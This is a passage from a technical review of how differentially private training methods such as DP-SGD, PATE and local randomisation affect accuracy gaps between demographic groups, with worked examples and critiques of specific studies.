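Esipova and colleagues give another reason to think direction matters more than noise. They tested versions of DP-SGD that shrink nearly all gradients in a batch by the same factor, which mostly preserves the direction. On MNIST, these versions needed a learning rate 10 to 20 times as high, and the noise term grows with the square of the learning rate. The noise term was much larger, yet the gaps narrowed on all four datasets. They argue that random noise tends to cancel out over many steps, while a consistent error in direction accumulates. This is better evidence than the digit test because it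 includes noise, although the higher learning rate may itself have helped.

They also derived a condition for when the error in direction harms one group more than another. It depends on how far clipping turns the batch gradient away from each group's gradient. The worked batch only just meets this condition, and the minority group loses more. On the Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups, their formula closely tracked the actual difference in harm from the error in direction. Tran and colleagues' earlier formula failed at every step to identify the group that clipping harmed more.

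The proof again assumes a convex loss, but the Adult network's loss was not convex. The split between length and direction also depends partly on convention. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order of the two corrections changes the amount attributed to each, and that no version separates them completely.

### A bound for two-layer networks

The analyses so far look at one step at a time. The upper limit that Xu and Chen derived for each group's loss instead covers a whole DP-SGD run. It has three parts. One shrinks towards zero as training continues, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the error due to privacy, which is at most a constant times

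m / (Λ · γ · F).

Here m is the number of neurons for each class, and γ is the group's share of the training data. The other two quantities depend on the group's feature, the pattern that identifies its class, whose strength is ‖u‖:

- **The clipping factor** is Λ = C / (‖u‖ + s√d), where s is the strength of the irrelevant background variation in the data and d is the number of input values in each part of an example. It is small for groups with long gradients, which clipping shortens most.
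- **The feature-to-noise ratio** is F = ‖u‖ / σ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the average gradient.

The privacy error grows when any of Λ, γ or F falls. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and both have the same clipping factor and feature-to-noise ratio. The error term is proportional to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for the large group and 1/0.1, or 10, for the small one, so it is nine times as large for the small group.

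A stronger feature helps less than the ratio F suggests, because it also lengthens the gradient and so lowers the clipping factor. In DP-SGD, σ_n is σC/b, where b is the batch size. Substituting this into the formula gives

m · (σ / bγ) · (1 + s√d / ‖u‖).

The clipping threshold has cancelled out, leaving the noise multiplier σ divided by bγ, along with a penalty for faint features. Here bγ is the average number of examples from the group in a batch. In the worked batch, σ/bγ is 0.8/2, or 0.4, the inverse of the minority's pull of 2.5 times the noise. The threshold cancels only while it is low enough to clip the group's gradients. Raising it above that point adds noise without increasing the group's pull.

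Xu and Chen tested the theory on 450 artificial examples in four groups. The groups' features had strengths of 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the groups made up about 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the data. The last group's privacy error should be about 13 times the first group's, according to the formula. The loss generally rose with the noise, groups with stronger features had lower loss, and the gaps between groups widened. However, the largest group had the strongest feature and the smallest had the weakest, so the test cannot separate the effect of group size from that of feature strength.

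The result is an upper limit with unknown constants, so an error term nine times as large does not mean nine times the loss or nine times as many mistakes. Xu and Chen also derived a lower limit on the expected loss. This limit rises as a group's share or its feature-to-noise ratio falls, which is firmer evidence that both quantities matter. It does not contain the clipping factor, so it gives no similar support for the role of clipping.

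The proof relies on strong assumptions. There are two classes, each with one common and one rare feature, and all four features are at right angles, so what the network learns about one group cannot help it with another. Each example consists of one feature and one patch of random variation. Each batch must contain at least a fixed fraction of the dataset, the features must be much stronger than the privacy noise, and the network's loss must never get near zero on any example. However, the proof allows ReLU networks and does not need a convex loss, unlike the conditions Tran and colleagues and Esipova and colleagues derived for unequal harm from clipping.

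### Whether clipping or noise is the main cause

Tran and colleagues observe that the clipping threshold determines which term dominates. The noise is proportional to the threshold, so a very high threshold adds a lot of noise but clips nothing, while a very low one adds little noise but removes most of the gradient. This holds for a fixed learning rate. Developers who lower the threshold usually raise the learning rate to compensate, which scales the noise in each update back up.

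Changing the threshold in the worked batch, with σ fixed at 0.8, shows what each group gains and loses.

| Threshold | Minority's share of the pull | Minority's pull divided by the noise | Majority's pull divided by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 2.5 | 318 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.5 | 254 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 restores the minority's original share, but the minority's pull relative to the noise stays the same because both grow tenfold. The majority's pull becomes ten times weaker relative to the noise. Raising the threshold further harms both groups. Separately, stronger privacy, meaning a smaller ε, requires a larger σ. At a threshold of 1 and σ = 5, the value in most of Tran and colleagues' experiments, the minority's pull would be 0.4 times the noise and the majority's about 41 times.

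A simpler calculation shows how ε and the threshold interact. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, limited the expected error in a group's average gradient for one batch:

error ≤ C / (ε · b_k) + (1/b_k) · Σ max(0, |g_i| − C),

where b_k is the number of examples from group k in the batch and the sum runs over their gradients g_i. The first part comes from noise and the second from clipping. The true error is at least half this limit. The formula treats each gradient as a single number and uses Laplace noise, a different distribution from the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. Its ε covers one batch, not the whole of training.

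For the minority in the worked batch, the limits are as follows.

| ε for the batch | Threshold | Error from noise | Error from clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

At ε = 1.25 with a clipping threshold of 1, clipping causes nearly all the error, and raising the threshold to 10 more than halves the total. At ε = 0.33, the same change increases the error because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of less clipping. The majority's error is at most about 0.12 in all four cases.

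Stricter privacy can also increase the harm from clipping by lowering the threshold that is best for the batch as a whole. Xu and colleagues show that this threshold is the length of the kth longest gradient, where k is 1/ε rounded up. In the worked batch, this is the longest gradient at ε = 1.25, so the threshold is 10 and clips no gradients. At ε = 0.33, it is about the third longest, which belongs to the majority, and the threshold drops to 0.8. A developer who tuned the threshold for overall accuracy would then clip both minority gradients to less than a tenth of their length.

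In their survey, Yao and Juarez say that private training can widen the gap without clipping but not without noise, and that neither is sufficient by itself. The claim about noise is nearly true by definition, since training without noise is not private. The claim about clipping is more informative and agrees with the analysis of output perturbation. Clipping could still cause most of the harm in DP-SGD, even if it is unnecessary in general.

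With a low threshold and a moderate ε, clipping better explains why one group falls behind, mainly because it turns the batch gradient away from that group. Noise then makes it hard for the group to catch up. The evidence for ranking clipping first is not strong, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping alone and noise alone lowered accuracy on the scarce digit equally. With a high threshold or a very small ε, noise is the main cause. Adjusting the threshold mostly trades harm from one for harm from the other. If all of a group's gradients are clipped, its signal can grow relative to the noise only if each batch contains more of its examples or the noise multiplier falls. With a fixed amount of data, both changes usually weaken privacy.

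## Whether group size or group difficulty decides who loses

Clipping and noise most harm groups with large gradients and groups whose predictions change easily. A group may have these traits because it has few examples, or because its data are hard to classify regardless of how many examples there are. Collecting more records from a small group should help if size is the problem, but may do little if the data are hard to classify.

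### Changing the size of one group

The clearest evidence that group size matters comes from experiments that shrink one group and change little else. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of 8s in MNIST and of women in Dutch, a census dataset used to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. They also trained models on the Adult income data, first in its original form and then with equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost under DP-SGD compared with ordinary training.

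| Dataset | ε | Groups and number of records | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full | 6.23 | Digit 2: 5,958; digit 8: 5,851 | 8.5; 7.2 |
| MNIST, few 8s | 6.55 | Digit 2: 5,958; digit 8: 500 | 7.1; 68.1 |
| Dutch, original | 2.66 | Men: 30,273; women: 30,147 | 15.3; 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 3.29 | Men: 30,000; women: 10,000 | 8.6; 24.0 |
| Adult, original | 3.1 | Men: 30,527; women: 14,695 | 7.4; 2.8 |
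| Adult, balanced | 3.99 | Men: 14,000; women: 14,000 | 5.4; 1.9 |

With the full set of digits, the 8 lost slightly less accuracy than the 2. When the 8 had only 500 training images, it lost 68 points, while the loss on the 2 barely changed. The digit was the same in both experiments, so its scarcity must have caused the larger loss. In the Dutch data, women lost less accuracy than men when the groups were equal in size, but nearly three times as much after the researchers removed two thirds of the women. The private model was then right about only 46.6% of women, which is worse than random guessing. It may have applied patterns learned from men.

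The number of examples does not alone determine how much accuracy a group loses. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping threshold from 1 to 5 at the same ε, the accuracy loss on the underrepresented digit 8 fell from 68 points to 11. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' private model had lost 20 points on the same digit, with 500 images of it.

### Faces at five ratios

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, varied group size over a much wider range. They trained a network, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect smiles in 30,000 CelebA photographs, half of them of smiling people. They reduced the number of men from 9,000 (30%) to 6,000, 3,000, 300 and 30 (0.1%), adding women to keep the total the same. They trained at ε = 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15.

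The accuracy gap between women and men hardly changed until there were 999 women for every man. With 30% men, the researchers report a disparity of about 5 percentage points at both ε = 16.2 and ε = 4.98. With 0.1% men, it was 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 at ε = 4.98. In their introduction, the researchers call these figures extra disparity due to privacy, but their charts show the gap itself, so privacy may have widened the gap by less than these figures.

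At ε = 1.15, the gap stayed closest to the non-private model's at every ratio except the most extreme. The private model was also much less accurate. With 10% men, its overall accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 91.7% without privacy.

Farrand and colleagues conclude that even small imbalances can cause a disparate impact. Their experiment does not show this, because they never trained on equal numbers of men and women. The 5-point disparity with 30% men could therefore have nothing to do with the imbalance. They also report no repeated runs, which matters most for the results with only 30 men.

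Surprisingly, 300 men were enough when 500 images of the digit 8 were not. This is probably because men's smiles look much like women's, so the model could learn most of what it needed from the women. A model can't learn what an 8 looks like from images of other digits. Hansen and colleagues' experiment on hair colour, which also used CelebA, fits this explanation. Their model lost a lot of accuracy on blond men despite having 1,387 training images of them, and the other photographs may have misled it because few of the men in them were blond. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that size matters most for groups whose patterns differ from everyone else's.

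### Census data on which men lose more

On the Adult dataset, Xu and colleagues found that private logistic regression lost more accuracy for men than for women, both when men were twice as numerous and when the groups were equal in size. Esipova and colleagues also found a larger loss for men with a neural network. They sampled about 14,000 men and 14,000 women and trained at ε = 3.41. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.9% for men and from 92.2% to 88.5% for women, so the gap widened by about 7 points even though the groups were equal in size.

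The Dutch results also conflict with the idea that "the poor become poorer". Xu and colleagues' non-private model was more accurate for men (80.1%) than for women (77.4%), yet men lost more under DP-SGD. Men also lost more in Esipova and colleagues' version of the task, but there the non-private model was less accurate for men (79.9%) than for women (86.9%). Which group counts as difficult can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the data and train the model.

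Men may lose more accuracy than women on the Adult dataset simply because more of them are high earners, rather than because their records are more difficult. Roughly 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the cleaned dataset earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted that nobody earns that much would be right about 69% of men and 89% of women. Xu and colleagues' private model scored 68.7% for men and 88.4% for women on the original data, and Esipova and colleagues' model scored 69.9% and 88.5%. Both models had probably learned little more than to make that same prediction for everyone.

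Better training removes most of the effect. When Esipova and colleagues changed the clipping method and raised the learning rate, their private model matched the non-private one for both sexes, with the same data and ε. Demelius and colleagues also trained their private models better, and the gap on Adult widened by less than a point. The balanced Adult experiment shows that a gap can widen without any imbalance, but it is weak evidence that men's records are inherently harder to learn privately.

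### How distance to the boundary affects errors

The leading alternative to group size as an explanation for who loses is distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score and approves everyone who scores above zero. Groups A and B have the same number of applicants, and half of each group would repay. In group A, the scores of applicants who would repay are spread evenly from 2 to 6, and the scores of those who would default from −6 to −2. In group B, the ranges are 0 to 4 and −4 to 0. The lender classifies everyone in both groups correctly.

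Suppose privacy noise moves the cut-off from 0 to 1. The lender still makes no mistakes in group A, but it refuses the quarter of group B's reliable borrowers who score between 0 and 1, which is 12.5% of group B. Moving the cut-off down to −1 would do equal harm by approving defaulters.

| Shift of the cut-off | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Accuracy gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5 |
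| 3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This calculation does not depend on group size. If group B had ten times as many applicants as group A, the same shift would misclassify the same percentage of group B.

The gap first grows and then shrinks, because a large enough shift ruins the predictions for both groups. In *Privacy at a Price*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found this pattern on Adult, on a bank's marketing data, and on MNIST with 2,000 training images of the digit 8. They averaged at least 300 DP-SGD runs at each setting, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

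Group size can still matter by changing how far a group's examples lie from the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small group often has a small decision region, the range of inputs to which the model gives that group's label, so noise easily pushes its examples across the boundary. Xu and colleagues' digit results are consistent with this. When they removed most of the training images of the digit 8, accuracy on 8s fell from 99.2% to 92.9% even without private training, so some 8s had crossed the boundary without any added noise.

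### Dataset size, complexity and input length

The size of the whole dataset affects how far the boundary moves. In the version of output perturbation that Tran and colleagues analysed, one record can move the trained model's parameters by at most 2/(nλ), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Doubling n therefore halves the noise if λ and ε stay fixed. If that reduced the shift in the lending example from 1 to 0.5, errors in group B would fall from 12.5% to 6.25%.

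Xu and colleagues attribute men's larger losses on the census data partly to the relative complexity of men's records. They inferred this complexity from men's long gradients and did not measure it separately. On the original Adult data, the average gradient at the end of private training was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women. Without privacy, it was 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. Men's long gradients could therefore result from poor private training rather than from more complex data.

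Tran and colleagues also point out that a longer vector of input values for a person raises the curvature of the loss, and so the harm from noise. They showed that the trace of a group's Hessian equals the average squared length of its inputs for a linear model trained to minimise squared error. By this formula, output perturbation is fair in this setting if groups have equal average squared lengths, not equal average lengths as they state. For example, a group whose inputs all have length 2 has the same average length as a group split evenly between lengths 1 and 3, but their average squared lengths are 4 and 5.

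*On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) reports that input length and closeness to the boundary also affect excess risk under PATE. A possible remedy for linear models is to transform the inputs before training. *Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (2024) derives an excessive risk gap of zero for a model with randomly generated features, because the trace no longer depends on a group's data.

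Input length explains differences in loss better than differences in accuracy. In a linear classifier with no constant term, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Doubling all of a person's inputs doubles both the score and the effect of any noise in the weights, so the noise changes the prediction exactly as often as before. Input length can still affect accuracy through clipping during DP-SGD. It also depends on how researchers scale the data, such as whether they record income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

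### Which factors are necessary

Yao and Juarez selected 20 studies from more than 200 search results and asked which factors are necessary for private training to widen a gap. A factor is necessary if the gap cannot widen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that the gap will widen.

| Factor | Necessary? | Main basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | The definition of private training |
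| Clipping, or a particular private method | No | Other private methods can also widen gaps |
| Model and training settings | Probably not | A theorem about very rare groups |
| Small dataset | Probably | Theory, with some experiments |
| Unequal distance to the boundary | Probably | Theory, with some experiments |
| Group imbalance | Probably not | The smile and balanced Adult experiments |
| Input length and data quality | Unclear | Very few studies |

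The judgements on noise and clipping are based on logical argument. The judgement on imbalance has the best experimental support, since one balanced dataset on which the gap widens is enough to show that imbalance is not necessary for this. The smile experiment adds little because it had no balanced condition.

Moving the decision boundary can affect two groups differently even if they are equally far from it, although Yao and Juarez reason that the effects should be similar. For example, one group might consist only of reliable borrowers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and another only of defaulters with scores spread evenly from −4 to 0. Both are equally far from a cut-off of 0, but raising it to 1 misclassifies a quarter of the first group and nobody in the second. Random noise would harm both groups equally on average, since it can push the cut-off either way, but a lender deploys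 only one model. Clipping can also push the cut-off in the same direction in every run.

The claim about small datasets is hard to test because Yao and Juarez give no size threshold. In one experiment, Esipova and colleagues trained models to predict gender from about 160,000 CelebA photographs at ε = 2.49. Accuracy fell by 15.7 points for people with glasses and by 9.3 for everyone else. If that dataset counts as small, almost any dataset on which a gap widens could too. Mangold and colleagues' bound supports the claim in theory, but not for most deep networks.

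Yao and Juarez also infer that a small dataset and unequal distances are together likely to be sufficient, since these are the only two necessary factors they identified besides noise. This does not follow, because necessary factors may not be sufficient even in combination. On balanced Adult, better settings removed the widening without any change in the data.

A developer who knew which factors were necessary would still not know how much each one matters. Smoking is not necessary for lung cancer, but it causes most cases. Likewise, imbalance is not necessary for a gap to widen, but making the digit 8 scarce increased its loss by 61 points. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that the literature lacks evidence on the factors' relative importance.

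### An experiment to separate size from difficulty

Most experiments cannot separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty because the small group is also a difficult one. People with glasses made up only about 6.5% of the CelebA photographs, and the non-private model was already 6 points less accurate for them. The digit 8, which was also scarce, was already hard to classify.

A better experiment would vary size and difficulty independently. Researchers could keep the MNIST training set at 50,000 images while cutting each of the ten digits in turn to 2,000, 500 and 100 images. If size decides who loses, easy and hard digits should lose about the same amount of accuracy at 500 images. If difficulty decides, the digits that lose most at 500 images should also lose most when all ten are equally common. With the Dutch data, researchers could reverse Xu and colleagues' experiment by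 training on 10,000 men and 30,000 women. If men then lost much more than the 24 points women lost as the minority, size alone could not explain the result.

Such a study would need the same ε throughout, settings tuned for private training, many runs, and large test sets for every group. It should also measure how much a model can learn about each group from the others, which researchers could do by training a non-private model without that group's examples and then testing it on the group. A model trained only on women's faces would probably recognise most men's smiles, whereas one trained without any 8s would never label an image as an 8.

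## PATE and other private mechanisms compared with DP-SGD

Nearly all the experiments on group size and difficulty used DP-SGD, so some of their results may come from that method rather than from privacy itself. The best-studied alternative for classifiers is PATE, which adds noise to teacher models' votes instead of gradients and needs no clipping. Other methods add noise to the finished model, to the loss function, or to people's data before anyone collects it.

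### How PATE works

PATE needs a private dataset with labels and a public dataset without them. It works as follows.

1. Split the private data into k parts that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model, called a teacher, on each part in the ordinary way.
3. Show a public example to every teacher and count the votes for each class.
4. Add random noise to each count, and label the example with the class that has the highest noisy count.
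5. Repeat for as many public examples as the privacy budget allows, then train a new model, the student, on the examples and their labels.

The developer releases only the student. Each person's record belongs to one part of the data, so it can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides that change. Every new label uses up some of the privacy budget. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, show that m labels cost a total of

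ε = mγ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(γ − 1),

where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise in each count. The developer can choose any γ above 1 and picks the one that gives the smallest total. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 labels cost about ε = 1.8 and 1,000 labels cost about ε = 6.

### Close votes and thinly spread groups

Suppose 250 teachers vote on whether a lender should approve an applicant, and the noise in each of the two counts has a standard deviation of 40. The noise in the difference between the counts then has a standard deviation of 40√2, or about 57. The label flips if this noise outweighs the winner's lead, which happens with probability

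1 − Φ(lead / (√2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Vote | Lead | Chance that noise flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| 250–0 | 250 | 0.0005% |
| 200–50 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 160–90 | 70 | 11% |
| 130–120 | 10 | 43% |

Groups on which the teachers disagree therefore get worse labels. If the teachers usually split 200–50 on applicants from group A and 130–120 on applicants from group B, noise flips about 1 in 250 labels for group A and more than 2 in 5 for group B.

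Accuracy falls by less than the flip rate because the majority is often wrong when the vote is close. Suppose the majority is right in 60% of 130–120 votes. Noise that flips 43% of these labels lowers accuracy to 51%, a loss of 9 percentage points, and the remaining errors come from the teachers.

PATE also spreads a small group thinly across the teachers. If the private data contain 500 images of the digit 8, each of 250 teachers gets two on average, and a random split would leave about 34 teachers with none. Those teachers could never vote for an 8, so accuracy on 8s would suffer even without noise. The student may also have too few examples. If 8s make up about 1% of the public images too, 100 labelled images would include only about one 8.

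### What widens the gap

Tran and colleagues analysed PATE using excessive risk, with a student trained on the same teachers' exact votes as the non-private model. In the later version of their analysis, *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, the difference in excessive risk between any two groups is at most

2 · G · E[Δ] + ½ · β · E[Δ²].

Here Δ is how far the noisy votes move the student's parameters, G is the length of the longest group-average gradient, and β bounds the curvature of each group's loss. For logistic regression, E[Δ] is at most the average of p·‖x‖ over the public examples, divided by λ, where p is an example's flip probability, ‖x‖ is the length of its input, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters.

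The bound does not show which group loses more, because a flipped label in one group changes parameters that all groups share. Experiments on credit-card data, repeated 100 times, give more direct evidence. Examples close to the decision boundary were more likely to have their labels flipped, and examples with higher flip probabilities had higher excessive risk. Raising λ narrowed the difference between groups but could make the student model less accurate.

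More teachers make the votes more robust to noise. At σ = 50, a value used in these experiments, noise would flip a unanimous vote of 20 teachers 39% of the time, but a unanimous vote of 150 teachers 1.7% of the time. Tran and colleagues found that larger ensembles narrowed the difference in excessive risk and raised accuracy, although very large ones could lower accuracy because each teacher had too little data.

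However, their measure misses the harm from spreading a small group across many teachers. If the teachers never learn to recognise the group, a student trained on their exact votes will also fail on it. The excessive risk could then be close to zero even though an ordinary model trained on all the data would have done well on the group.

### Soft labels

Tran and colleagues propose training the student on soft labels, which are the noisy vote shares, instead of only the winning class. If the teachers vote 130–120 for approval, the soft label without noise is 52% approval and 48% refusal. Noise that changed the counts to 120–130 would reverse an ordinary label but move the soft label by only 4 percentage points.

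Soft labels narrowed the difference in excessive risk between groups on several datasets, including bank customers, voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, and photographs of faces. Accuracy was about the same or better. The method also does not require information about which group each person belongs to.

Tran and colleagues calculate that soft labels cause no extra privacy loss, because PATE already adds enough noise to protect the counts. This holds for the formula above, but some tighter calculations give a lower privacy loss for near-unanimous votes when PATE releases only the winner. A developer who releases the counts loses that reduction. Soft labels also cannot correct the errors of teachers that have seen too few examples of a group, since the vote shares will be wrong too.

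Some versions of PATE reduce privacy loss by skipping public examples on which the teachers disagree. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* warns that this could create a sampling bias, with the student getting the fewest labels for the groups that are hardest for the teachers to classify. *SF-PATE* (2022) changes PATE to enforce fairness directly.

### PATE and DP-SGD on the same digits

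In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. For MNIST they used 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit, with ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. For SVHN they used 2,500 images of the digit 8 and up to 5,000 of every other digit, with ε = 5 and 8. They used 50 teachers for PATE and trained each model five times.

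On MNIST, PATE was roughly twice as accurate on the digit 8 as DP-SGD at the same ε, and its results varied less between runs. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's noise obscures the signal from a rare class at every update, whereas PATE trains its teachers without noise, and that the teachers' different errors partly cancel out in the vote. On SVHN, a harder task, both methods scored below 5% on the 8, worse than random guessing among ten digits, so PATE offered no useful advantage for the rare class.

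Poor training of the DP-SGD model may explain much of the MNIST result. If PATE was about twice as accurate on the 8, DP-SGD cannot have scored much above 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 77% with the same number of 8s at ε = 6.23. Xu and colleagues cut the accuracy loss on the digit from 68 points to 11 by changing only the clipping threshold. Uniyal and colleagues report one learning rate for each method and no search for better settings.

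ε may also not have meant the same thing for both methods. PATE's accuracy on the 8 was stable from ε = 0.5 to ε = 15, which is surprising with only 50 teachers. If noise may flip a unanimous vote at most 1% of the time, the developer could label about one image at ε = 0.5, 100 at ε = 5 and 700 at ε = 15, by the formula above with δ = 10⁻⁵. The tighter calculations could allow more labels when the teachers nearly all agree, but Uniyal and colleagues do not explain how they calculated ε for PATE.

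They also varied the number of teachers. A single teacher did poorly, 10 gave the best and fairest results, and 50 did worse, especially on the digit 8. Accuracy on the 8 fell almost to zero with 250 teachers on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, a harm that excessive risk does not capture. With 250 teachers, each had about two images of the 8 and 20 of every other digit.

With only 10 teachers, noise overwhelms the vote, and the same calculation allows about four labels at ε = 5. A developer who uses PATE therefore has to choose between giving each teacher enough examples from a small group and having enough teachers for the vote to withstand the noise. More private data would help with both.

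PATE had another advantage over DP-SGD in this comparison because it had access to unlabelled public data. Tran and colleagues assume that the public examples come from the same population as the private ones. A company may be able to collect photographs of house numbers, but Uniyal and colleagues point out that PATE cannot be used for medical tasks if no patient notes are public. Public data that leave out a minority would also give the student model few chances to learn about that group.

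### Output perturbation and the functional mechanism

Output perturbation adds noise only to the finished model. Because it does not clip gradients, it cannot turn the training gradient away from a small group, as DP-SGD can. The noise still does the most harm to groups whose loss has high curvature.

The amount of noise depends on the size of the whole dataset. For a logistic regression model with inputs of length at most 1, a penalty strength of λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.1 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 records, it falls to about 0.01. Output perturbation can therefore work well for simple models with plenty of data, but not for deep networks, because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can affect them.

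The functional mechanism adds noise to the loss function before training. For logistic regression, it replaces the loss with a polynomial, using the approximation

ln(1 + e^z) ≈ ln 2 + z/2 + z²/8,

where z is the model's score. The private data then affect the loss only through the polynomial's coefficients. The developer adds noise to these once and finds the parameters that minimise the noisy polynomial. A model with 10 inputs has 65 such coefficients, and one with 100 inputs has 5,150, so the noise becomes a serious problem as the number of inputs grows.

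Fioretto and colleagues describe two versions of the functional mechanism, from 2019 and 2020, that aim for demographic parity. Both add a fairness requirement, so their results do not show whether the mechanism alone widens gaps between groups less than DP-SGD does.

### Randomising data before collection

Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it, as in a coin-flip survey, so they do not have to trust the organisation that collects it. For any two values a person might have, the probabilities of sending a given report differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

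Randomised response extends the coin-flip method to attributes with k possible values. It reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. At ε = 1, a reported sex (two possible values) is true 73% of the time, but a reported age (74 possible values) is true only 3.6% of the time, so randomising age is almost the same as deleting it.

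Several studies have found that randomising sensitive attributes under local differential privacy reduces disparities. In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) tested seven local methods on three datasets. They randomised four sensitive attributes, such as sex, race and age, in the training data and tested the models on unrandomised data. On Adult, at ε = 0.25, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 37 percentage points to about 34, while accuracy and other performance measures fell by only about 1%.

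The accuracy gap did not always improve. On Texas census data about public health insurance, the gap between people with and without a disability grew from 17 points to about 30 with all seven methods. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this kind of widening with DP-SGD, so the paper's title is too strong.

Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, found a similar conflict between fairness measures. In one experiment, the difference in positive predictions fell from 23 points to 15 when they randomised one attribute, and to zero when they randomised all the sensitive ones. The accuracy gap, however, stayed the same or grew. When the original model was already nearly fair on some measure, randomising the data could make it less fair.

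Parity can improve while the accuracy gap widens. Suppose a lender has records of 200 men and 100 women who are alike in every other recorded way. Among the men, 120 repaid and 80 defaulted. Among the women, 45 repaid and 55 defaulted. A model that follows the majority in each group approves the men and refuses the women, so its predictions are correct for 60% of the men and 55% of the women.

Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, give a formula for what happens after randomised response. Let d be the number of people in a group who repaid minus the number who defaulted, which is 40 for the men and −10 for the women. If p is the probability of a true report, the expected difference among people recorded as women is

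d′ = p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 40.

At ε = 1, p is 0.73 and d′ is about 3.5, so the model now approves women as well as men. The difference in approval rates disappears, but accuracy for women falls from 55% to 45%, which widens the accuracy gap from 5 points to 15.

The same noise can also produce parity by making the model refuse everyone, as it would if d were 10 for the men and −40 for the women. In the same 2024 paper, Makhlouf and colleagues prove that, among people who are otherwise alike, randomised response never increases the difference in positive predictions or reverses its direction. Their proof assumes that the model always predicts the majority outcome, and it does not cover the accuracy gap.

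Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the local method that most weakens the link between group and outcome. For two groups of different sizes, their method chooses the reported group by coin flip for members of the larger group, and reports the true group with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2 (82% at ε = 1) for members of the smaller one. On COMPAS at ε = 1, this reduced the difference in positive predictions to 24.3 points, compared with 26.8 for a leading non-private fairness method at the same 68.1% accuracy. They did not measure the accuracy gap.

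The privacy guarantee in these studies is also much narrower than that of DP-SGD. It covers the sensitive attributes but leaves people's other attributes and their labels unprotected. An attacker might still use those to tell whether a person was in the training data. Protection from the data collector is an advantage, but ε = 1 for a person's sex is not equivalent to ε = 1 for their whole record.

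Ghoukasian and Asoodeh write that no known result shows local differential privacy to be incompatible with fairness, although such a result exists for ordinary differential privacy. This difference depends on protecting only some attributes. If people randomised their whole records at a given ε, any model trained on the randomised records would also satisfy ordinary differential privacy at the same ε, for datasets that differ by replacing one record. The theoretical limits for very small groups would therefore apply to that model too.

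### Comparisons at equal ε

Even with the same ε, the methods differ in what they protect and what they need.

| Method | Where the noise goes | What the guarantee covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Gradients at every step | Whole record | A separate gradient for each example |
| PATE | Teachers' votes | Whole private record | Unlabelled public data |
| Output perturbation | Finished parameters | Whole record | A limit on one record's effect on the parameters |
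| Functional mechanism | Coefficients of the loss | Whole record | A loss that a simple polynomial can approximate |
| Randomised response in the studies above | Sensitive attributes | Those attributes only | People or devices that randomise the data |

Few studies compare different kinds of private methods at equal ε. Yao and Juarez report that some alternatives widen gaps less than DP-SGD, but warn that results often only seem to conflict because experimental settings are inconsistent. For image generators, *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* (2021) found much smaller disparities with PATE than with DP-SGD.

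Recent studies have mostly compared variants of one method, and none of the three described here compares DP-SGD with PATE. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) compares ordinary training, DP-SGD and a modified DP-SGD at ε = 10. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) compares private methods for improving worst-group accuracy and builds its own method on DP-SGD. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compare their method with other local methods and with non-private fairness methods.

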